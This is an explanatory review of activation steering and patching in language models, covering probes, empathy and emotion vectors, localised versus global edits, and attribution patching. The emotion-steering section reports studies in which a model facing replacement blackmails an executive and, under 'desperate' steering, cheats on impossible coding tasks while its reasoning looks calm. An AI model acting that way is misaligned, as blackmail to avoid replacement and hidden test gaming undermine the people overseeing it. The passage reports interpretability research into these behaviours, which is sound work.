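# Localised interventions on language model activations: do they recover a concept's causal influence, and are they more selective than global steering?

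## Concepts, model components and where one can intervene

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it, by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that is associated with a concept such as sentiment, truthfulness or empathy. Moving the activations along this direction sometimes puts more of the concept into the text, as intended, but it can also have little effect or make the text incoherent. Localised interventions aim to improve on this by editing only the parts of the network through which the concept affects the output.

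*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) shows that a direction that detects empathy almost perfectly can steer it much less reliably. Cadile studied empathy as the willingness to set a task aside to help someone in need, and computed a direction for it in each of three small open models from pairs of texts, one empathic and one task-focused. On held-out pairs, the direction's AUROC (the chance that a random empathic text scores higher than a random task-focused one) was between 0.996 and 1.00 at each model's best layer. Adding the same direction to the activations during text generation worked in 65.3% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7% for Phi-3-mini, but in only half of cases for both when the scenario involved suicide. The third model, Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, became more empathic 94.4% of the time, but produced empty or garbled text when Cadile steered it away from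 empathy.

So the activations contain something that tracks empathy very closely, but intervening on it only partly changes whatever makes the model act empathically. Understanding why requires knowing where an activation comes from.

### How a transformer builds its activations

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own vector, 3,584 numbers long in Qwen2.5-7B, which the layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (a block of simple units called neurons), which works on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their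 results to it rather than overwriting it.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, write the update as a sum. With slightly changed symbols, the stream $h$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{a=1}^{H} W_O^{(\ell,a)} z_i^{(\ell,a)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ runs over the layer's $H$ attention heads and $m$ is the output of the MLP. Since every layer does this, the stream at any depth is just the original token embedding plus everything that every earlier head and MLP has added. A *component* is any one of these contributors: a head, an MLP, or a single neuron within an MLP.

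The output of a head has two forms, and the difference matters for steering. For one head, leaving out the layer and head labels,

$$A_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(h_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$, which depend on the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$, determine how much position $i$ takes from each earlier position $j$. The head's output before projection, $z_i$, is a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The matrix $W_O$ projects $z_i$ up to the full width of the stream, and the head writes the result, $W_O z_i$. For given attention weights, the value and output matrices together determine what the head writes. An experimenter can therefore intervene separately on which positions a head attends to and on what it would copy from them.

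Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Concepts have to share dimensions, which is called superposition. Whatever a component adds also stays in the stream until a later component removes it.

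### Reading a concept and pushing on it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a concept from activations. High accuracy can mean that the activations contain the concept in an easily readable form. However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, which is why careful studies include control tasks with random labels.

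For pushing, most researchers use a steering vector made from a difference in means. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, collect responses to prompts that induce a trait (the set $T$) and to neutral prompts (the set $N$), average the activations of each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

During generation they add the vector to the activation at some chosen place,

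$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. Cadile used the same recipe but scaled $v$ to length one, and used that one vector both as the probe and as the push. The gap between reading and steering in that experiment therefore cannot come from having read along one direction and pushed along another.

### The possible sites, from widest to narrowest

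The formula $h' = h + \alpha v$ does not specify where to apply it. The options range from the entire network to a single unit.

| Site | The edit |
|---|---|
| All layers, all positions | add $\alpha v$ to $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for every $\ell$ and $i$ |
| One layer, all positions | add $\alpha v$ to $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for one $\ell$ and every $i$ |
| One layer, chosen positions | add $\alpha v$ for one $\ell$ and, say, only the last $k$ tokens |
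| One attention output | add a vector to the summed output of one layer's heads, before it joins the stream |
| Single heads | add a vector to $z_i$ for a few chosen heads |
| Single neurons | raise, lower or zero the activation of a few chosen neurons |

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) used a causal test to pick one layer and a span of final token positions, then compared injecting a vector there with applying the same vector at every layer and position. In a 32-layer model, adding $\alpha v$ at every layer adds thirty-two times as much to each position as adding it once, so the two conditions differ in dose (the total amount added) as well as in site.

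The ladder also combines two separate choices into one order: which token positions to edit and which components to edit. Chebrolu and colleagues' injection changes the whole stream at a few tokens, whereas Izawa and colleagues edit three heads of one layer at every token of the response.

The lower rungs are less different from the upper ones than they look. A head's output goes straight into the stream, so adding $\alpha u$ to $z_i$ has exactly the same effect as adding $\alpha W_O u$ to the stream just after that layer's attention. Steering a head *is* steering the residual stream, with a particular kind of vector. What changes is where the vector comes from. A mean difference taken from the stream includes whatever every earlier component wrote differently for the two sets of texts: the trait itself, and also tone, length, vocabulary and anything else that happened to differ. A mean difference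 taken from one head includes only what that head wrote differently, and it can reach only the 64 or 128 dimensions that the head can write to. For this kind of additive edit, choosing a component largely means choosing which part of the mean difference to keep. (Edits that overwrite an activation or shut a component off are another matter, since what they do depends on what the component would have written.)

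### What it means for a concept to have causal influence

With the prompt and weights fixed, one can change only a concept's representation at some site and let the remaining layers run. If the concept in the output changes, the representation has causal influence at that site. A probe cannot establish this because it does not change the activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that readable representations may be epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but unconnected to the output, and treats readout plus steering as a stricter test than either alone.

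Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) report an example of this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of more interpretable features, to compare the features that a truthfulness probe for the model Gemma-2-9B relied on with those that drove the model's answers. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped the answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used flipped it in 6%, and removing random features flipped it in 1%.

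Removing a direction from a model's activations and adding more of it are different tests, and their results can disagree. Elazar and colleagues introduced a removal test that deletes a direction found by a probe and checks whether the model gets worse, which shows whether the model was using that direction. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction produces more of the concept. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found a direction whose removal lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along it did not correct the model's mistakes.

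The most exact account of why a readable direction may do so little comes from Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They measure a concept by the total probability of next tokens that express it. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities over its vocabulary, $r_c$ a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest, and $J$ the matrix that says how the output scores shift when $h$ moves slightly. Then a small push along $v$ changes the concept's probability by approximately

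$$\sigma_p(Jv)\,\cdot\,\sigma_p(r_c)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,\,Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. The first factor, capacity, asks whether the push changes the output at all. Raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities untouched, so only the spread of the changes counts. Responsiveness, the middle factor, depends on how much room the context leaves. If the concept's tokens hold a share $q$ of the probability it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is small when the concept is nearly absent and small again when it is already saturated. The last factor, alignment, asks whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

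Because the factors multiply, a failure in any one of them is enough to make steering fail. Across four model families and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, and poor alignment could reverse it, so that steering toward a concept suppressed it. The output was sensitive to a median of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's width. Difference-in-means vectors had 26.4% more capacity than probe directions, so training a direction to detect a concept is evidently a poor way to get one that steers the model well.

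This suggests another explanation for the flat response in the suicide scenario, which Cadile interprets as resistance to steering in safety-critical material. The models' replies there were already quite empathic before steering, and steering would have just as little effect on a concept that was already near its maximum.

Shafran and Geva also found that the effective directions change with context. A direction's causal influence therefore depends on the site and the set of prompts, and a claim to have found "the" empathy direction needs to specify the prompts.

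Recovering a concept's causal influence means finding a site where an intervention works after a cruder one failed or did damage. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, sound and images. Emotion was most readable at layer 27, but injecting a joy direction there raised the measured probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as a random direction of equal size. Injecting it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the probability by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap between the layer that reads best and the layers that steer best, but part of the gap comes from injecting the direction at four layers instead of one. A fairer comparison is with layer 18 alone, which raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, with a confidence interval that just includes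 zero. Layer 27 looks like a bad place to intervene, but these results don't show how much of the rest of the gap comes from using better layers and how much from using more of them.

### Two hypotheses about where to push

Izawa and colleagues argue that because the residual stream gathers the output of all earlier components, steering it also amplifies information unrelated to the target, and the text loses coherence. They propose intervening instead on the components where the trait arises. Chebrolu and colleagues go further and call behavioural alignment "fundamentally a localization problem."

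This argument combines two mechanisms that need different fixes. The first is an impure vector. The mean difference includes off-target differences between the two sets of texts, and $\alpha$ multiplies them along with the concept. Taking the vector from a few well-chosen heads could fix that. The second is superposition. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* notes that when features share directions, adding one inevitably disturbs others. This would be true even of a pure vector. Head-level steering does not avoid the problem in general, because the head's output is added to the same residual stream. Steering at only a few token positions at least leaves the other positions unedited.

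The rival hypothesis is that a concept spread through the network is best changed everywhere. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitSteer* that high-level concepts develop across many layers, so a single site captures only a fraction of them, and later layers can move the residual stream back toward its original course after a single intervention. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) select heads by their causal effect, but acknowledge that steering all heads gave equivalent control on some models and tasks. They suggest that global steering may suit broadly represented concepts, while concepts that are weakly represented or made of several interacting variables may need localised intervention.

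Information persists in the residual stream, so a single head at layer 12 could write something that a probe can read at every layer above. Finding a concept readable at twenty layers therefore does not show that all twenty produce it, which weakens a common argument for the rival view.

Better evidence comes from *PIVOT* (2026), which steered models toward particular tutoring moves and controlled for dose. It compared steering at twelve layers with a single push at layer 20, scaled up to a comparable total size, and steering at twelve layers worked better for every move. However, early-to-middle layers contributed most, so layer 20 may have been a weak choice for the comparison. *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that the benefit of steering at all layers depended on the model. Saadatinia and colleagues warn that pushes at successive layers compound, since each one changes the input to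 all later layers, until fluency collapses. Their method pushes at several layers, but only along features whose directions agree from layer to layer.

The hypotheses predict different results when both edits are used to shift the target concept by the same amount. If localisation is right, the narrow edit should change less of everything else, such as fluency, accuracy and unrelated traits. An edit's selectivity is the ratio of wanted to unwanted change. If the rival hypothesis is right, the narrow edit should either fail to shift the concept that far or need to be so strong that the text becomes incoherent first.

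## What probes and residual-stream steering show about empathy and emotion

Most steering experiments on empathy and emotion add one vector to the whole residual stream, either at a middle layer or wherever a probe did well. Localised methods have to beat this simpler approach.

### What the empathy probes detect

Cadile took the concept from Empathy-in-Action, a benchmark of five game scenarios in which helping a distressed person interferes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts for these scenarios, one under a system prompt to be compassionate even if that reduced efficiency, and the other under a prompt to treat everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise. Cadile ran the texts through Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B (a Llama model trained to drop its safety guardrails) and averaged the activations over each text. He used 35 pairs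 to compute the direction and 15 to test it.

The near-perfect detection scores come from those 15 pairs. The scores don't depend on obvious vocabulary, at least in Phi-3, where deleting 41 words such as "compassion" left the AUROC at 1.0. However, Cadile also scored 100 random directions, and one in twenty reached about 0.86. The two sets of texts therefore probably differ in many ways, so a perfect score doesn't show that the probe is detecting empathy.

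Cadile then found a correlation of 0.71 between the Phi-3 probe's scores and human empathy ratings of 12 texts that Phi-3 had written. This is better evidence that the direction tracks empathy, but it still tests only whether the probe can detect empathy, not whether the direction influences what the model writes.

The other two models' probes did not agree with Phi-3's on the same 12 texts. The correlation was −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy along differently oriented axes, but orientation makes no difference when each model processes the texts itself and is scored with its own direction. That must have been the method here, because a Phi-3 vector has 3,072 numbers and a Qwen activation has 3,584, so one model's direction could not have been applied directly to the other. Either 12 texts were too few (a true correlation of 0.5 would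 be compatible with Qwen's result), or the three probes were tracking different things even though they all did almost perfectly on the original contrast.

Cadile suspects that Phi-3's direction measures "absence of task focus" more than empathy, because every text had a negative score. The sign is weak evidence, since the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. A better reason for the suspicion is that every empathic text in the contrast was also the less task-focused one, so a difference in means cannot separate empathy from a lack of task focus.

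### Adding empathy and taking it away

Cadile steered the models in scenarios about delivering food, listening to a suicidal person, and protecting someone from harassment. In the harassment scenario, steering at −10 made Qwen write about collecting coins efficiently, while steering at +10 made it write about stepping in to support the victim. Qwen's text stayed coherent up to ±20. Phi-3 became consistently more empathic only at +20.

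The success rates should be compared with about 50%, the rate that chance alone would probably produce. Cadile tested Qwen at eight non-zero strengths and Phi-3 at ten, and the rates by layer and scenario are all multiples of one eighth for Qwen and one tenth for Phi-3. A "success" therefore seems to be a single strength at which steering moved empathy in the intended direction, which random variation between samples would do about half the time. Both models scored 50% in the suicide scenario at every layer, and Qwen's overall rate of 65.3% is only modestly higher.

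Cadile's results don't support his conclusion that the best layer for detection need not be the best for steering. He says Qwen's layer 16 steered better than layer 12 "despite equal detection performance", but the AUROC was 1.00 at layer 16 and 0.964 at layer 12. Layer 20 came between them on both measures, so detection and steering ranked the three layers in the same order.

When Cadile subtracted empathy, Dolphin produced garbled text that included fragments of code and the word "move" over and over. He suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but notes that one uncensored model is too few to establish this. A difference in effective steering strength could also explain the result, because Cadile used the same scale of strengths for all three models even though the gap between empathic and task-focused texts was much smaller in Dolphin's activations.

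| Model and layer | Gap between the two sets of texts | Largest push | Push relative to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 16 | 12.34 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Phi-3, layer 12 | 5.20 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Phi-3, layer 8 | 2.61 | 20 | 7.7 |
| Dolphin, layer 16 | 1.68 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Dolphin, layer 12 | 0.99 | 10 | 10.1 |

Dolphin received a far larger push than Qwen by this measure. But the size of the push doesn't fully explain Dolphin's breakdown, because Phi-3 at layer 8 received a push of 7.7 times the gap and still wrote coherently at least 90% of the time. It also doesn't explain why Dolphin broke down in only one direction.

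*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that nominal steering strengths compare poorly across models. Similar strengths changed the emotion reading by less than 20 in one Llama model and by 7,591 in a Gemma model, largely because the models' activations are spread differently. These are changes in activations, although the paper calls them behavioural, and steering along a direction naturally raises the reading along that direction.

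*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an asymmetry similar to Dolphin's. Three blind raters agreed that steering along an axis from anger to joy changed the tone as intended, but the joyful text stayed fluent while the angry text became garbled profanity. An experiment that steers only toward the pleasant end of a concept can therefore miss most of the damage its vector can do.

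### Emotion vectors that change behaviour

In the most extensive study of emotion steering, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, to reduce the influence of unrelated features. This gave one vector per emotion at each layer.

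The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reports taking Tylenol, raising the dose to a dangerous level makes the "afraid" vector more active, even though the rest of the prompt stays the same.

To test causal influence, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then steered at several middle layers, only on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities were evenly matched before steering, the model would choose the steered one 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% of the time with the "hostile" vector.

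Across the 35 emotions in this experiment, the correlation between a vector's activity and the model's preferences predicted how much steering with that vector changed those preferences (r = 0.85). Valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, could account for most of this relationship, because it is the main axis along which the vectors differ and the 35 emotions ranged from strongly liked to strongly disliked. The result is good evidence that valence drives the model's preferences, but weaker evidence that each emotion has a separate effect.

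The unsteered activities served as controls, ensuring that a change in score reflects the steered descriptions and not a general shift in how the model chooses. They cannot show what an arbitrary vector of the same size would do, but disruption alone would be unlikely to raise scores with one vector and lower them with another.

Steering also affected more serious behaviour, including blackmail. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased this rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*,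 give the range as 0% to 72%.

Stronger steering towards an emotion did not always produce more of the associated behaviour. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. In coding tasks with impossible requirements, steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic takes this as evidence that an emotion vector can shape behaviour without showing in the text.

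The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to calling these patterns functional emotions. They think that Claude's vectors look more like learned representations of what emotion words mean, whereas human emotions reorganise attention and motivation over time. Their objection doesn't undermine the causal results, since a representation of the meaning of "desperate" can still change what the model does.

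Another concern is that steering might work only through the text, with the steered model writing gloomier passages, reading them back, and acting accordingly. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tests whether steering can affect choices without changing the text. A model first wrote short passages about two meaningless "zones" without steering. It then processed the same text again with a valence vector added only at the tokens about one zone, and was asked to choose a zone with steering off. The visible text was identical in every condition, so any effect had to come through the stored activations that later tokens attend to.

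The choice shifted in proportion to the dose, and this effect was robust in five of seven models. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser found almost no such shift in the base version of OLMo-2-32B. The shift emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Whether a vector steers a model can therefore depend on how the model was trained, even when the intervention site and method stay the same.

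### Why a readable direction may not steer

Two small experiments, posted on a forum in 2026 without peer review, show the gap between reading a concept and steering with it more clearly. One used OLMo-3-32B and computed a direction representing regard for human values, including empathy and fairness, from 135 pairs of responses. A probe separated held-out pairs perfectly at all five layers tested, which ranged from layer 16 to layer 48 of the model's 64. Steering worked cleanly at layer 24, but strong steering was unstable at layer 32, and steering at layers 40 and 48 had almost no effect. These steering results are provisional because the author had not finished the blind human ratings of the steered text.

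The other experiment gave Gemma 3 12B a blackmail scenario like Anthropic's. By the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would blackmail with an AUROC of 0.74. Steering against the probe's direction only lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise for 15 to 20 runs per condition. An earlier version seemed to work better, but steering in a random direction with the same strength suppressed blackmail just as much. Deleting the probe's direction from every layer reduced blackmail to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

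Failures like these have at least four possible explanations. The direction may be a by-product that later components don't use, the push may come at the wrong layer, or the direction may mix the concept with others. Finally, the push may appear to succeed only because it has damaged the model and so changed its behaviour.

| Experiment | By-product | Wrong layer | Mixed direction | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
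| Cadile | Unlikely in Qwen, whose text changed both ways | Open; few layers tested | Open; empathy always meant less task focus | Open; no random pushes in steering |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | Ruled out | Not needed; steering worked | Partly addressed by removing neutral variation | Unlikely; effects had opposite signs |
| Berg and Kaiser | Ruled out in five models | Open in the other two; middle layer only | Partly addressed in the same way | Ruled out by random pushes |
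| Forum test on OLMo | Unlikely at layer 24 | Likely cause of failure at layers 40 and 48 | Partly addressed; sentiment and length checked | Open |
| Forum test on Gemma, blackmail direction | Open | Less likely; three layers tested | Open | Explains the apparent successes |

Disruption is the easiest of the four to check, by pushing equally hard in random directions, but the experimenter must also measure coherence, because making a model incoherent can also remove the behaviour being measured. The Gemma experiment tested a second direction, from calm to desperate. A push towards calm cut blackmail to 13%, and every output was coherent. At twice that strength blackmail disappeared, but it also disappeared under four random pushes of the same size. The calm push left 73% of outputs coherent, whereas the random pushes left none, so their outputs were too garbled to contain blackmail. The 13%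 result has no random push of matching size to compare it with.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that process images. Adding and subtracting an emotion vector moved the models' emotion predictions in opposite directions, and random vectors of equal size did not reproduce the pattern.

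*Representation Without Control* provides the clearest candidate for a by-product. It tested whether Gemma 3 4B gambles differently after a gain or loss that is settled rather than still open. A direction at layer 18 separated the two situations on new prompts. Bets were larger on prompts further along this direction, but that relationship vanished once the analysis controlled for features such as topic and amount. Steering in opposite directions didn't produce opposite effects, and the median change in the bet was zero at every strength. The direction seems to record a fact about the prompt that the model doesn't use when betting. But the experiment steered at only one layer and one token position, so a poor choice of site could also explain the steering result.

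The best evidence on mixed directions comes from a medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. It looked for a signal of "overthinking", where a model that usually answers a question correctly gets it wrong after long reasoning. About 88% of the direction it found was shared with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. None of the 29 ways of steering corrected the mistakes, and pushing along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Deleting the overthinking direction did harm that ten random deletions did not, which counts against the direction being only a by-product and against the harm being general disruption. By the same measure, a direction for refusing requests was almost entirely specific to refusal, and steering with it worked. Two concepts are too few to establish a rule, and the overthinking probe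 was only about five points more accurate than always guessing the more common class.

A probe with perfect accuracy doesn't identify a unique direction. In the OLMo experiment, different ways of computing the direction from the same data gave vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.40 to 0.44. In the Gemma experiment, the blackmail direction that failed and the desperation direction that worked had a similarity of about 0.75. The difference between the two directions may explain why only one worked, but they were also applied at different layers and strengths.

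Probe accuracy alone doesn't identify the best layer to steer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes for truthfulness, sentiment and knowledge of obscure facts across the layers of three models, and found that accuracy varied little from three eighths of the depth onward. In the three multimodal models that Wang and colleagues tested, emotion steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, but OLMo's layer 40 is within that range and was unresponsive. Steering at an earlier layer doesn't reliably help either. In MiniCPM, one of those three multimodal models, emotion was most readable at layer 10, but steering worked best at layer 19.

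The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered towards happiness at a single layer and found that the effect on probe readings disappeared within a few layers, with no change in the model's behaviour. Steering over a range of layers made the effect last to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, the correction by later layers that Saadatinia and colleagues also describe. Alternatively, the added vector may still be present, but the later probes may measure a different direction and fail to detect it. Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening on the later components as well, since probe readings alone cannot show which components respond to the steering.

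## How patching finds the components that carry a concept

Activation patching tests components separately. It replaces one component's output with the output that component produced on a different input, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Steering the residual stream, by contrast, changes the input of every later component at once.

### One replacement at a time

Much of the work on patching uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". If Mary gives the apple instead, it should continue with "John". Patching one attention head between these two inputs takes three runs:

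1. Run the model on the contrasting input (Mary gives the apple) and store the head's output, $z'$.
2. Run it on the original input (John gives the apple) and record the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token.
3. Run it on the original input again, but overwrite the head's output $z$ with $z'$ and let everything downstream recompute.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, define the head's indirect effect as the change this causes in a chosen output measure, for which they use a logit difference. With $y$ for "Mary", $y'$ for "John" and $\ell$ for a logit,

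$$\mathrm{IE} = \big[\ell(y') - \ell(y)\big]_{\text{patched}} - \big[\ell(y') - \ell(y)\big]_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose "Mary" leads by 3 on the original input and "John" leads by 3 on the contrasting one. If the patch cuts Mary's lead to 1, the indirect effect is 2, a third of the full difference of 6 between the two inputs.

The contrasting input determines which components patching can find. Mueller and colleagues point out that if it contained a random third name, the task would become choosing the right name over a random one, which may involve different components. Cadile's empathic texts were also less task-focused than the non-empathic ones, so patching between the two sets would find components that carry either difference, as long as they affect the measured output.

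A well-chosen contrast can also show what information an activation carries. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example the correct answer was "coffee", while a contrasting story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks had the answer "tea". They copied the residual stream at the last token from the contrasting run into the original run. Between layers 34 and 52, this made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the original story, and only beyond layer 56 did it make the model answer "tea". A measure that compared only tea with coffee would have missed the "beer" result, which suggests that the activation at layers 34 to 52 holds the answer's position in the story and that the model has not yet looked up the drink.

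### From one token to a whole response

Empathy usually shows up across a whole response, so a single logit difference is a poor measure of it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues extend patching to this case. They take pairs of prompts such as "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb", and store the model's response to each. Then they patch one head while the model processes the flower prompt, and compute how likely the model now is to produce the bomb response $r'$ rather than the flower response $r$:

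$$\mathrm{IE} = \log \pi(r' \mid x,\, z \leftarrow z') - \log \pi(r \mid x,\, z \leftarrow z')$$

Here $x$ is the flower prompt and $\pi$ is the model's probability of writing the whole response, so $\log \pi$ is a sum over the response's tokens. Strictly, an effect should also subtract the same difference measured without the patch, but that baseline is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking.

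The method needs no human or model to judge new text, because it only scores responses that already exist. However, its scores depend on the wording of those responses as well as the concept, so it may underrate a head that makes the model refuse in different words from the stored refusal. Pairs with long responses also tend to count for more in the average, since they have more tokens to add up.

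### Estimating every patch at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. This is practical for heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in 97 minutes on their slowest task. But the model also has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and patching them all at the same rate would take a month.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from gradients. Let $M(z)$ be the measured output as a function of one component's activation, with the original input held fixed, and let $\delta = z' - z$ be the change that the patch makes. A Taylor expansion gives

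$$M(z + \delta) - M(z) = \nabla M(z) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The left side is the exact indirect effect. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla M(z) \cdot (z' - z)$$

Two forward passes supply $z$ and $z'$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

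Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the difference with the sign reversed, as original minus contrast, which would give the best heads the lowest scores. This is probably just a misprint, because the heads they chose with the estimate steered about as well as those they chose by exact patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also uses original minus contrast, but correctly, since its score measures how much of the original behaviour the patch removes.

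Suppose a patch changes two numbers in an activation by $(-1, 2)$, the gradient is $(0.1, 0.6)$, and exact patching gives an effect of 0.7. The gradient estimate is $-0.1 + 1.2 = 1.1$, which is too high by 0.4 because of curvature, meaning that the gradient changes between $z$ and $z'$. If the second-order term accounts for the whole gap, then $\delta^{\top} H \delta = -0.8$, and the gradient at $z'$ would give an estimate of $1.1 - 0.8 = 0.3$. The average of the two estimates is 0.7, which matches exact patching. *Integrated gradients* builds on this idea by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

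Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these gaps between estimated and exact effects. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they averaged the estimate's error over the five components with the largest exact effects. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so anyone keeping only the top 20 by the estimate would have dropped it.

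Most of the curvature arises in the layers downstream of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that a neuron's own curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature through the whole network, and that correcting for the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse. They instead compute $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ through the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass. Their warning score is half the size of this term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the example above, the score would be $0.4 / 1.1 = 0.36$, just over their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

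Adding the second-order term in five small steps cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% for indirect object identification. It helped much less with factual recall, where the four largest errors in the study fell by only 6% to 21%. So attribution patching is a reasonable way to shortlist components, but the shortlist should be generous and exact patching should confirm it.

### Putting a component in and taking it out

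Patching a concept into a run that lacks it tests whether a component is *sufficient* to shift the output. Ablation tests whether the component is *needed*. The experimenter starts with a run that has the concept and removes one component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on an input without the concept. Let $a$ be an input with the concept, $a'$ an input without it, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the output on $a$ when component $M$ takes its value from $a'$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the two quantities as

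$$\text{necessity} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

Patching a head in (a test of sufficiency) and ablating it can give opposite results. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, patching in one works, but removing one does nothing. If the job needs both heads, removing either one breaks it, and patching in only one has no effect. Adding a concept by steering is more like the sufficiency test, and suppressing a concept is more like ablation, so the best heads for adding a concept may not be the best for suppressing it.

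The choice of input to ablate on also matters. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried a version of their method that sets each head to zero on the *original* prompt, for example a request for prose, and checks whether verse becomes more likely. A head scores well if it was keeping the output in prose. Such a head doesn't necessarily write anything about verse, so amplifying it may not help.

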